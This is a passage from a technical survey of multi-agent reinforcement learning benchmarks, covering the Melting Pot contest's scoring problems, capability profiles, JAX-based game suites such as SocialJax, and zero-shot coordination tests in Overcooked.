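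The feedback teams received on 12 of the 51 final scenarios probably made a modest difference at most. If a team used it to gain 0.2 points on each of the 12, its plain average over all 51 would rise by about 0.05. Ranking the teams again on the other 39 scenarios would show whether any places changed.

A more serious problem is that the top two teams' results varied widely between games. The definition requires success in many environments, so a team that fails badly in one of four games does not meet it, however high it scores in the other three.

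### Skill at the game

A high score may also reflect ordinary skill at a game, because agents can practise each game without limit. Marlshmallows' agents took the shortest route to their targets and attacked while opponents were waiting to fire again. These habits would help against almost any bots and don't involve cooperation.

Suppose one team's agents average 100 points among themselves and 80 with the bots, while another team's average 60 in both cases. The first team wins the contest, even though only its score drops with unfamiliar players. Its agents may just be faster at finding apples. Reporting the self-play score beside the score with bots would reveal such cases. The comparison should not replace the score with bots, however, because agents that ignore other players completely might also score the same with everyone.

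Tests can also measure cooperation from what agents do. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test for language-model agents, measures reciprocity this way in repeated two-player games. It takes the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates right after the other player cooperates, and subtracts the share in which it cooperates right after the other player defects. Tit for Tat scores 1, because it always cooperates after cooperation and never after defection. An agent that always cooperates scores 0, as does one that always defects. *M3-BENCH* measures forgiveness as the chance that an agent cooperates with a player who defected two rounds ago but has since cooperated. It also records how often an agent defects in the last few rounds, when the other player has little time left to retaliate.

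These measures depend much less on skill. An unskilled agent that finds few objects in the Prisoner's Dilemma could still reciprocate perfectly. But somebody has to decide which actions count as cooperation. This is fairly easy when players collect objects labelled "cooperate" and much harder in Territory: Rooms, where claiming a wall might be fair or greedy depending on whose room it is in.

### Inferring abilities from scores

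Trivedi and colleagues also tried to work out what each entry was good at. They used 16 tags, such as "visitor", "defense" and "flexibility", to mark the demands each scenario makes on agents. They then used a statistical model called a *measurement layout* to infer each entry's abilities from its scores. This gave each entry a *capability profile*, a list of estimated abilities instead of a single score.

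*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with the example of an agent looking for a reward hidden behind a wall. To succeed, the agent has to understand that hidden objects still exist, remember where the reward was, and find a way there. If it fails, any of these abilities could be missing. But if it does well in other tasks that require memory and navigation, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

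A measurement layout does this with probabilities. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each ability and narrows the range as it takes in the agent's results. The contest version compares each ability $a_j$ with the corresponding demand $d_j$ and multiplies the results:

$$\text{predicted score} = \text{noise} \times \prod_j \sigma(a_j - d_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

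Estimated ability at Clean Up, for instance, ranged from 1.28 for one entry to 2.22 for another. If a demand counts as 1 when it applies, the two entries' factors for Clean Up are 0.57 and 0.77. Because the factors are multiplied together, one weak ability lowers the prediction even if all the others are strong.

Burden and colleagues tested the method on 30 simulated agents. One group of researchers gave the agents set abilities, and a second group, which didn't know what these were, tried to infer them from the agents' results. The second group described the agents correctly in about 75 per cent of cases. The model was good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise able agent, but it couldn't detect "fraudsters". These agents went to wherever they had last seen the reward, which can be mistaken for an understanding of hidden objects.

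This failure matters for Melting Pot because a hand-written rule can imitate a social ability in the same way. An agent that gets a reciprocating bot to start cleaning and then leaves might score high in scenarios tagged for reciprocity without reciprocating. A profile based on these scores could therefore list an ability the agent lacks.

### How much 51 scenarios can support

Trivedi and colleagues checked the profiles by holding back some of the results of eight entries and comparing three ways of predicting them. The simplest was to guess each entry's average score. XGBoost, a general-purpose prediction program, gave the best predictions but no profile of abilities. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the square root of the average squared error, a rough guide to the typical error.

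| Method | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entry's average score | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| Capability profile | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost | 0.012 | 0.11 |

The errors listed for the eight entries average 0.055, 0.026 and 0.013, slightly different from the printed averages. The methods rank in the same order either way.

The profiles therefore contain real information, but how much they improved predictions varied a lot between entries. For one entry, the profile predicted no better than the average score, with an error of 0.017 for both. For a low-ranked entry, it cut the error from 0.120 to 0.012. XGBoost had an advantage over the profiles because it was trained on all 408 results from the eight entries, while each profile used only the 51 results from one entry.

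Fifty-one results are not many for estimating eight abilities. Trivedi and colleagues trained each profile on 90 per cent of them, tested it on the remaining five or so, and repeated this three times. The estimate for each of the four game abilities depends mainly on results from that game, which would be about 13 scenarios if the games were equally represented. If an entry's scores within a game vary by about 0.2, its average over 13 scenarios has a standard error of about 0.06. Two entries would then have to differ by roughly 0.15 for the difference to clearly exceed chance variation between scenarios. The scores are therefore enough to identify an entry that is very poor at the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not to rank entries with similar abilities.

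Running more episodes per scenario doesn't solve this, because eighty episodes with the same bots give a precise score for that scenario but little evidence of how the agent would do with different bots. Burden and colleagues warn that inferring many abilities at once requires many varied tasks, and the test battery they drew on for the simulated agents has over 13,000 tasks.

*Beyond the high score* used the same contest results to look more closely at social abilities. All five people who wrote it had also worked on the contest report, so it isn't an independent critique, but its conclusions are quite critical. It also shows that the tags "teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis could tell which of the two an agent was good at. "Partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" also shared identical scenarios. The analysis dropped duplicates and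 tags that were not associated with lower scores, which left seven.

Its model gives each entry a probability $\theta_j$ of having each ability and a *base chance* $\rho$, which replaces $\theta_j$ whenever a scenario doesn't make demand $j$. The predicted score is the product of all seven numbers. The next table gives some published estimates for one of the winner's entries and one entry from a lower-ranked team. The last three rows follow from this formula.

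| | Winner's entry | Team 5's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Ability as a visitor | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Ability to reciprocate | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Predicted score with none of the seven demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Predicted score with only the visitor demand | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Predicted score with only the reciprocity demand | 0.14 | 0.19 |

By these estimates, the winner's entry does better when a scenario requires no social skills or only requires being a good visitor, but worse when it requires reciprocity. *Beyond the high score* reports a similar pattern across entries. Those with high scores tended to have a high base chance, while some with lower scores were better at reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. The paper suggests that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit.

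That is plausible, but the base chance is weak evidence for it. An entry that does well overall tends to get a high base chance, because the number enters the prediction for every demand that a scenario doesn't make. A scenario with none of the seven demands may still require flexibility, one of the tags the analysis dropped. The reciprocity estimates are more informative because they go against the overall ranking.

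Even these estimates are less certain than they look. For reciprocity, the model gives a range of 0.38 to 0.45 for the winner's entry and 0.66 to 0.76 for Team 5's. The ranges are this narrow because the analysis split each scenario's 80 episodes into 16 blocks and treated the resulting 816 blocks as separate results, although they come from only 51 scenarios. It also assigned blocks to training or testing individually, so nearly every scenario would have appeared in both. Its tests therefore show that the model can predict further episodes of familiar scenarios, which is much easier than predicting an agent's behaviour with new co-players.

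### Repairing the score

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the contest. First, hand-written rules had overfitted to the focal score more than trained agents had. The organizers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, but had not anticipated that people would write rules to exploit it. Second, the organizers should have ranked teams on each game separately. Third, they should have used several measures of social welfare. Trivedi and colleagues also recommended more varied scenarios and a closer look at the bots' returns.

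| Proposed change | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rank teams on each game separately | Winning through a few games | Agents can exploit the bots in every game |
| Use more varied scenarios | Rules that fit only familiar kinds of bots | Focal players can still recognize one another and exclude strangers |
| Measure the bots' returns and several kinds of welfare | Gains at the bots' expense | Agents can look good by letting bots exploit them |

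The last change would probably have made the most difference to what teams built. Teams would have lost points for killing a harmless bot, and recognition signals would have remained useful mainly for harmless purposes such as dividing up work. None of the changes separates skill at the game from social ability. To do that, the organizers would need self-play scores or direct measures of behaviour.

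Many of the same people ran a successor, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, for language-model agents in a text-based environment called Concordia. It kept essentially the same definition of cooperative intelligence but measured it differently. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) state the stronger condition that the Melting Pot contest lacked: an agent should do well "if (and only if)" it takes advantage of opportunities for mutual gain. Their protocol scores agents by the proportion of players who cooperate jointly, so an agent can't raise its score just by taking from others. The drawback is that designers must decide in advance what counts as cooperation, and may overlook a good solution they did not think of.

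The organizers also tagged the scenarios before the contest began, compared several ranking methods, and had the best entries play with one another, where a private signal between a team's own agents is of little use. Every team had to use the same language model, which reduced differences in general ability. But overfitting remained a problem. According to Smith and colleagues, several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in the public scenarios than in the final ones.

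## Faster versions of the games in JAX

The agents that Leibo and colleagues and Agapiou and colleagues tested each trained for a billion steps, which few university groups can afford. The original games run on ordinary processors, and each copy of a game advances one step at a time. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, measured about 2,700 steps per second for one copy of Clean Up whose players acted at random. At that speed, a billion steps take

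$$\frac{10^9}{2{,}700} \approx 370{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 103 \text{ hours},$$

or more than four days, and that is before adding the cost of running and updating the agents' neural networks. Running many copies side by side helps, but only for people who have the processors. Guo and colleagues say that training in Melting Pot takes either over 1,000 of them or a great deal of time.

The cost also makes it hard to repeat an experiment often enough to rule out luck in training.

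### One game, thousands of copies

A graphics chip (GPU) is good at performing the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, and JAX, a Python library from Google, makes it fairly easy to use one this way. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) describes the usual method. A programmer writes the rules of a single game as a function that takes the current state and the players' actions and returns the next state. A JAX operation called *vmap* turns this into a function that advances a whole batch of games. If the state of one Clean Up game includes a list of river squares, each clean or dirty, the state of 4,096 games includes a table with 4,096 such rows, and one instruction updates them all. A second operation, *jit*, compiles the function for the chip, so the chip doesn't have to wait for the CPU to send instructions one by one.

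With JAX, the learning algorithm can run on the same chip as the game. In the older arrangement, the processor runs the game and the graphics chip runs the networks, so the computer keeps transferring observations and actions between them. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) lists avoiding these transfers as one of JAX's three main advantages, along with compilation and the ease of running many copies of a game.

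The JAX versions are less flexible. JAX requires the size of every array to be fixed before the program runs, so the number of players can't change during an episode. In JaxMARL, a player who leaves the game early stays in the arrays and submits dummy actions until the end. JAX programs also tend to compute both outcomes of a choice and discard one. If a single player in Clean Up fires the cleaning beam, the program may compute the effect of cleaning for all seven players and keep only the result it needs.

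Much of this work is wasted when the chip runs only one game, but with thousands of games, running them all at once matters far more than the waste.

### JaxMARL's two dilemma games

JaxMARL is a general library, and most of its games are fully cooperative. Its two social dilemmas are Coin Game, which has the same payoffs as Melting Pot's Coins, and STORM, which is modelled on the "in the Matrix" family. STORM players walk around an 8-by-8 grid, collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and fire a beam to interact.

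STORM differs from the Melting Pot games it is based on in ways that affect play. STORM's players start with nothing instead of one object of each type, so a player who collects only "cooperate" coins counts as cooperating with probability 1. After an interaction, both players freeze for five steps and show anyone nearby what they were carrying. The coins also change places between episodes. Rutherford and colleagues consider this especially important because, they argue, agents can solve even a large game without memory if it has too little randomness.

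10,000 copies of STORM ran at a combined 15 million steps per second on an Nvidia A100 graphics chip. Rutherford and colleagues recommend two STORM games as the minimum test for mixed-motive research, but admit this amounts to a single difficult environment and ask others to build more.

### SocialJax and its speed

*SocialJax* (ICLR 2026) provides JAX versions of nine games: Coins, Clean Up, Coop Mining, Mushrooms, Gift Refinement, Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, and the Open, Closed and Partnership variants of Commons Harvest. Players still see an area of 11 by 11 squares, but as a grid of numbers that stand for objects instead of an image of 88 by 88 pixels. This change probably loses little, judging by the 2023 contest, where each square was a single pixel.

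The games closely resemble the originals, but the maps and some of the rules are different. In Coop Mining, two to four players can share a piece of gold, whereas Melting Pot requires exactly two. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 point instead of scoring zero. Scores from the two suites are therefore not comparable, even when the games have the same name.

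Guo and colleagues measured speed on an A100 and 14 processor cores, with players acting at random. The table gives total steps per second.

| Game | One original copy | One JAX copy | 128 JAX copies | 1,024 JAX copies | 4,096 JAX copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 260,000 | 1,400,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 4,500 | 2,200 | 230,000 | 1,300,000 | 2,700,000 |
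| Commons Harvest: Open | 3,700 | 1,200 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 790,000 |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 100,000 | 430,000 | 610,000 |

A single JAX copy of Clean Up runs at less than half the speed of the original. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) reports the same pattern in some single-agent games. The speed advantage of JAX comes entirely from running many copies at once, and it levels off. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 copies of Clean Up raises the total speed by only about 40 per cent.

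With 4,096 copies running at once, the JAX version of Clean Up is about 226 times as fast as one copy of the original. This comparison slightly favors JAX, because a machine with 14 cores could presumably run 14 originals at once, which would reduce the advantage to about 16 times if they all kept up full speed. With 20 players instead of seven, Clean Up reached 1.3 million steps per second, more than double the speed in the table. More players should mean more work, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

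Guo and colleagues report that a full training run of a billion steps in Coins, including learning, takes under 3 hours with SocialJax. They estimate that the same number of steps in Melting Pot would take about 150 hours with RLlib, a widely used training library, and about 1,300 hours with Stable-Baselines3, another library. They extrapolated the Melting Pot times from its measured speed.

This is still a large saving, though not all of it comes from JAX. The Melting Pot agents processed colour images with over 23,000 numbers each, while the SocialJax agents processed a grid of 121 squares. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the games and networks can't be matched exactly. A comparison with Melting Pot's images shrunk to one pixel per square, as in the contest, would better show how much JAX itself contributes.

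Speed-ups also depend on how many training runs share the chip. *JaxAHT* (2026), a library for training and testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, timed a complete learning method in the robots' apple-collecting game. One run took about 8 minutes in JAX and 40 in PyTorch, an older and more common library, so the gain was about fivefold. With 300 runs at once, the gain was about 95-fold. In a much simpler game, Rutherford and colleagues finished 1,024 training runs in 198 seconds, while a standard library took 70 minutes for one. JAX may therefore help most with the problem of luck in training, because repeating an experiment many times takes little more time than running it once.

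### Checking that a game is a dilemma

Anyone who rebuilds a game with new maps and slightly different numbers may accidentally remove the conflict that made it interesting. Guo and colleagues checked their versions with *Schelling diagrams*, which go back to work by the economist Thomas Schelling in 1973. A diagram has two lines. One shows the average payoff to a player who cooperates, $C(k)$, and the other the payoff to a player who defects, $D(k)$, when $k$ of the other players cooperate. In these terms, a game with $N$ players is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

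1. Everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting: $C(N-1) > D(0)$.
2. Cooperating with cooperators is better than being the only one: $C(N-1) > C(0)$.
3. Defecting sometimes pays more than cooperating: $D(k) > C(k)$ when $k$ is small, when it is large, or both.

If defection pays when few others cooperate, the motive is *fear* of being exploited. If it pays when many others cooperate, the motive is *greed*. The payoff tables from Melting Pot's two-player encounters give one example of each combination:

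| Game | $C(0)$ | $D(0)$ | $C(1)$ | $D(1)$ | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Fear and greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Fear |
| Chicken | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | Greed |

Clean Up has no such table, so Guo and colleagues estimated its payoffs by having agents play the game. They used agents trained on the group's shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors. They mixed the two kinds in every proportion and averaged the returns over 30 episodes.

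Clean Up showed greed, because apples grow only once at least three players are cleaning the river, and after that a player does better by staying in the orchard. Coop Mining and the Prisoner's Dilemma also showed mainly greed. The other six games showed fear. In Commons Harvest: Open, a single defector severely harmed everyone else by eating the last apple in each patch. In the Closed version, it took more than one defector to do that much damage, because a defector that had stripped one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

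The diagrams are useful evidence that the games contain real conflicts, but they describe particular trained agents, not the best possible cooperator and defector. For example, Guo and colleagues report that a player in Coins does better by cooperating if the other player cooperates. Yet any coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, so a competent defector paired with a cooperator should earn at least as much as a second cooperator would. The defectors in the experiment may have been worse at collecting coins.

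Guo and colleagues' own classification of the games also differs from the diagrams in places. It lists Coop Mining as a Stag Hunt, where the motive to defect should be fear, and Mushrooms as a game of Chicken, where it should be greed. The diagrams showed greed in Coop Mining and fear in Mushrooms.

### Sharing only part of the reward

The 2021 and 2022 experiments compared two extremes, agents that learned from their own reward and agents that learned from the group's average. Guo and colleagues also tried points in between, using a method called *reward exchange*. During training, each of $n$ players keeps a proportion $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so player $i$ learns from

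$$U_i = s\, r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

They measure sharing by dividing how much a player gains when another player earns a point by how much it gains when it earns the point itself. This ratio is 0 for purely selfish agents and 1 for full sharing. With seven players in Clean Up, a ratio of 0.5 means that each player keeps a quarter of its own reward, not half, and receives an eighth of what each of the others earns. An apple is then worth twice as much to the player who eats it as to any other player.

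The table shows average returns in four of the games.

| Game | Selfish (0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Full sharing (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | **1,780** | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | **741** | 729 | 726 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | **420** |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | **505** |

In Clean Up, sharing half-way earned 1,780 points and full sharing only 970. Guo and colleagues suggest that some self-interest makes it easier for an agent to tell which of its actions earned a reward, a credit-assignment problem that Melting Pot's prosocial agents also had. Results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 340 at a ratio of 0.5 and 410 at 0.75, so the exact best ratio is uncertain, but all three intermediate ratios averaged more than full sharing. In Gift Refinement, though, any move away from full sharing hurt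 scores, presumably because a selfish player has so much to gain by keeping its tokens.

Partial sharing might also help agents play with unfamiliar players. Fully prosocial agents often did badly as visitors in Melting Pot, probably in part because their own return had counted for so little in training. At a ratio of 0.5 in Clean Up, an agent's own return counts for a quarter, compared with a seventh under full sharing. Guo and colleagues did not test their agents with unfamiliar players.

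They supplemented the returns with a count of cooperative behaviour in each game, such as the number of river squares cleaned. In Commons Harvest, the measure is the number of apples left on the map, which can mislead. In the Open version, agents penalized for earning too much relative to the others left about 38 apples, compared with 24 under full sharing. But they collected only 255 apples, compared with 420 under full sharing, so they were leaving apples for one another that nobody ate.

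### The strangers left behind

SocialJax reproduces Melting Pot's games but not its test of how agents behave with unfamiliar co-players. Guo and colleagues scored agents with the group they had trained in, and neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a held-out background population. In most of the training results, all the players shared one network, so each agent practised with copies of itself. A return of 1,780 in Clean Up is therefore a self-play score, and doesn't measure what would happen if three free riders joined.

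The Schelling diagrams come closest to testing agents with strangers, since they are made by putting separately trained cooperators and defectors into the same game. But Guo and colleagues used these mixtures to study the games, not to measure how well any agent adapts.

*CoDreamer* also left out the test scenarios, even though it used Melting Pot's original games, so speed didn't force the omission. Moving the scenarios to JAX would take substantial work, however. Melting Pot's bots take images of the original maps as input, so someone would probably have to train new bots for the grid versions, though training them there would take much less compute.

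An earlier package, *marl-jax* (Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar, 2023), put only the learning algorithm into JAX and left the games on ordinary processors, which kept the official scenarios usable. In Running With Scissors, self-play could not show whether an actor-critic algorithm or OPRE was better, because the game is zero-sum and both scored 0.00. With unfamiliar opponents, OPRE did better in all five scenarios, scoring 4.91 in one where the actor-critic algorithm scored −7.10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the actor-critic algorithm did better in all ten scenarios.

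Several JAX suites from 2026 do test agents on something new, but none of the following combines mixed motives with held-out co-players:

| Suite | What is new in the test | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| *JaxAHT* | Teammates | Fully cooperative |
| *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* | Teammates or kitchen layouts | Fully cooperative |
| *MARL-BattleGrounds* | Maps and nearly lost positions | Zero-sum, between teams |
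| *OpenSocialJax* | Hidden rules and layouts, for language models | Mixed-motive |

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) built its suite on a version of Overcooked. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended Clean Up and Commons Harvest. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) compared its suite with sixteen others. Melting Pot 2.0 was the only coordination suite among them that was not purely cooperative.

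## Partner tests in fully cooperative games

Most suites that test agents with unfamiliar partners use games in which every player receives the same reward. Their scores are easier to interpret than Melting Pot's because an agent cannot raise its own score at its partner's expense.

Shared reward also removes much of what Melting Pot tests. In Clean Up, a player can free ride by leaving the cleaning to others. A player who never cooks in a shared-reward kitchen game isn't free riding, because it loses as much as its partner does. Exploitation is impossible for the same reason, and a player who retaliated would lower its own score. A good score in these games is evidence that an agent can coordinate with unfamiliar partners, but not that it can protect itself from exploitation.

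### Same goal, different habits

Players who want the same thing can still fail to coordinate when several ways of playing work equally well. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both get 1 point if they choose the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the players can only guess, and they match one time in ten.

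If one lever instead pays only 0.9 points, a player who picks one of the other nine can expect about 0.11 points (1/9), because the partner could pick any of them. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so two players who both reason this way choose it and get 0.9 points every time.

Self-play misses this solution. Hu and colleagues' self-play agents settled on one of the better levers, scored 1.0 in training, and failed with separately trained partners. Their alternative, *other-play*, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game during training:

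$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[ J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \right].$$

$J$ is the expected return of the two players' policies, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling. Always pulling the third lever now gives a low expected return, because the partner's third lever is usually a different one. Agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with partners they had not trained with. The drawback is that someone must tell the algorithm which parts of the game are interchangeable.

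### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Hu and colleagues define *zero-shot coordination* as a problem for designers who build agents independently. The designers may agree on a learning rule beforehand, but not on the strategies that it produces. If the rule $\mathcal{L}$ turns a two-player game $\mathcal{M}$ into a pair of policies, its score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi, \pi' \sim \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M})}\left[ J(\pi^1, \pi'^2) \right],$$

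where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ come from separate training runs. Every partner has therefore trained by the same method, with the aim of playing well with strangers.

*Ad hoc teamwork* drops that assumption. The partners can be people, hand-written programs or agents trained in some other way. *JaxAHT* gives the goal for a single agent $\pi_e$ as

$$J_{\text{AHT}}(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-e} \sim \mathcal{P}_{\text{eval}}}\left[ J(\pi_e, \pi_{-e}) \right],$$

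where the testers choose $\mathcal{P}_{\text{eval}}$, the distribution from which the partners $\pi_{-e}$ come.

Tests of zero-shot coordination evaluate a learning rule and require no outside partners, while tests of ad hoc teamwork evaluate an agent with whatever partners the testers supply. Hu and colleagues write that in research on ad hoc teamwork the agent usually learns about its partners during play, whereas pure zero-shot coordination allows no time to update the policy. Melting Pot's scenarios resemble ad hoc teamwork, except that they involve conflicting interests.

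Success at zero-shot coordination doesn't guarantee success with other partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls high cross-play between training runs necessary but not sufficient for this broader success. If agents from separate runs of a method cannot work together, there is little reason to expect them to work with anyone else.

### Copies of human players

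*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version of Overcooked that most later work uses. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, plate the soup and deliver it for 20 points. The game has five standard kitchens.

Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play would be less suitable for fully cooperative games than for Go. An agent that plans for the other player to be perfect gains from an opponent's blunders in a two-player zero-sum game, but loses from a partner's blunders in a shared-reward game, especially if its plan depended on the partner doing its part.

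To test this without needing a person for every game, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them into two sets. They trained a *behaviour-cloning* model on each set, which learns to predict what a person would do in a given situation. Agents could train with one model and were tested with the other as their unfamiliar partner.

Self-play agents did very well when paired with each other, but with the test partner they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained with the first human model did much better. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker.

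These clones are rather poor stand-ins for people. They sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made them take a random action when they were stuck. In two of the five kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they performed much worse than the average person. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests that the recorded game ran too fast for people to react, in which case the clones would have copied people's delays. It also warns that versions of Overcooked vary greatly in difficulty, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

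### Partners that call for different responses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, generate partners without human data. They add random preferences to the game's reward $r$:

$$r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + \phi(s, a)^{T} w.$$

Here $\phi$ records which events happen when the players take actions $a$ in state $s$, such as picking up a plate, and the weights $w$ make some of them more or less rewarding. (This $\phi$ is unrelated to the relabelling in other-play.) One player trains on $r_w$ and the other on the ordinary reward, so the second learns approximately the *best response*, the policy that scores highest with that partner.

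Wang and colleagues select partners whose best responses differ, because partners that behave differently can still require the same response. For example, a partner that stands still and one that paces about in a corner both require the agent to do all the cooking. For each partner $i$, they count how often each event happens when the best response to that partner plays, and collect the counts in a vector $\theta_i$. They then look for a set of partners for which the matrix $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$ has a large determinant.

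Suppose the counts are onions potted and soups delivered. Two best responses with counts of (6, 2) and (5, 3) give a determinant of 64, while counts of (6, 2) and (2, 6) give 1,024 and identical counts give 0. The selection therefore favours partners that require the agent to do different work.

An agent can also be scored by dividing the points it earns with a partner by the points that the best response to that partner earns. If an agent earns 60 points with a weak partner and the best response earns 80, the agent scores 0.75. If it earns 120 with a skilled partner and the best response earns 240, it scores only 0.50, although it served more soup. Wang and colleagues found that existing algorithms scored lower on this scale with expert partners than with moderate ones.

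They also checked whether five algorithms ranked in the same order with different kinds of partner as they did with human partners. In Counter Circuit, the ranking with their partners matched the human ranking exactly (a rank correlation of 1.0), compared with 0.6 for human clones and 0.1 for self-play agents. In Coordination Ring, their partners and the clones tied at 0.9. The evidence that their partners match human rankings better than clones do therefore comes from one kitchen and five algorithms.

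*JaxAHT* draws its partners from hand-written rules, agents trained by several methods, and policies based on human play. With equal training budgets and careful tuning, no algorithm performed best in all five tasks. Fictitious co-play, an older method that trains an agent with self-play agents and their earlier versions, was among the strongest, even though researchers had designed newer methods to overcome its limits. Adding a component that models the partner helped in Overcooked, where partners take complementary roles, but hurt performance in a small version of the card game Hanabi.

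The *JaxAHT* experiments also showed that estimates of the best-response score can be too low, as with Melting Pot's exploiters. Some agents trained with varied partners outscored agents trained only with the test partner, probably because a single awkward partner can be hard to learn from.

### Unfamiliar states or unfamiliar conventions

An agent may fail with a stranger because their conventions conflict or because it is in a situation it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. An odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and names the animal.

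Bob needs no agreement with Alice, since odd and even always mean the same thing. Yet when Gessler and colleagues swapped partners between pairs trained by self-play, the new pairs failed, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all of the self-play Alices.

Gessler and colleagues then looked for the same problem in Overcooked. They trained ten agents in self-play, had every pair play together, and saved every tenth state of those games. The agents then went back to self-play, starting each episode from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training, without increasing the total number of steps. The agents therefore practised in situations that a stranger might create, without ever training with one another.

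| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own partner | Ordinary training: strangers | Saved states: own partner | Saved states: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Playing with strangers caused no problem in the first two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, the loss with strangers fell from 31 to 4 per cent, so unfamiliar states explain nearly all of the original loss. The loss fell from 64 to 24 per cent in Counter Circuit and from 55 to 26 per cent in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the old kitchens are unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

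That is convincing for three of the five kitchens, but in the other two, agents still lost about a quarter of their score. The experiment may also overstate the role of unfamiliar states. All ten agents started from the same pool of positions, which could have led them to develop similar habits even though they never trained together.

Conventions also seem to matter when people play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study of 25 people in which one agent met 5,000 situations in Coordination Ring. Of these, 2,349 pointed to one particular convention with a probability above 50 per cent.

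### Unfamiliar kitchens

If unfamiliar states cause much of the trouble, training in many kitchens should help even without new partners. *InfiniteKitchen* reports that self-play across varied kitchens consistently improved play with new partners. The generator in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) strips one of the five standard kitchens down to its walls and floor, then adds onions, plates, pots and serving points in new places while making sure the task remains possible.

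In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) object that such training assumes knowledge of the test kitchens. In their suite, agents train only in generated kitchens and then play in the five standard ones for the first time. The unfamiliar partners come from a population of 24 agents for each kitchen, including versions saved during training at 10 and 50 per cent of their final return. Agents also play with copies of themselves in the standard kitchens and 32 further layouts. An episode counts as solved if the pair delivers at least two soups.

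Nearly every method failed. The only method that partly succeeded combined a network made of several specialized parts with PAIRED, a method in which a second learner designs the training kitchens. The generators do not check whether a kitchen can produce soup, and even late in training some of the kitchens could not. As in Melting Pot's kitchens, low scores with strangers mean little if agents can't cook even with copies of themselves.

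### Kitchens that require communication

Gessler and colleagues' replacement, also called OvercookedV2, limits how far players can see and shows the required recipe to only one of them. Its new kitchens come in three kinds:

- **Grounded coordination.** The informed player can pay to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. Self-play agents save the cost by inventing private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter.
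- **Test-time protocol formation.** There is no button, but players learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they go.
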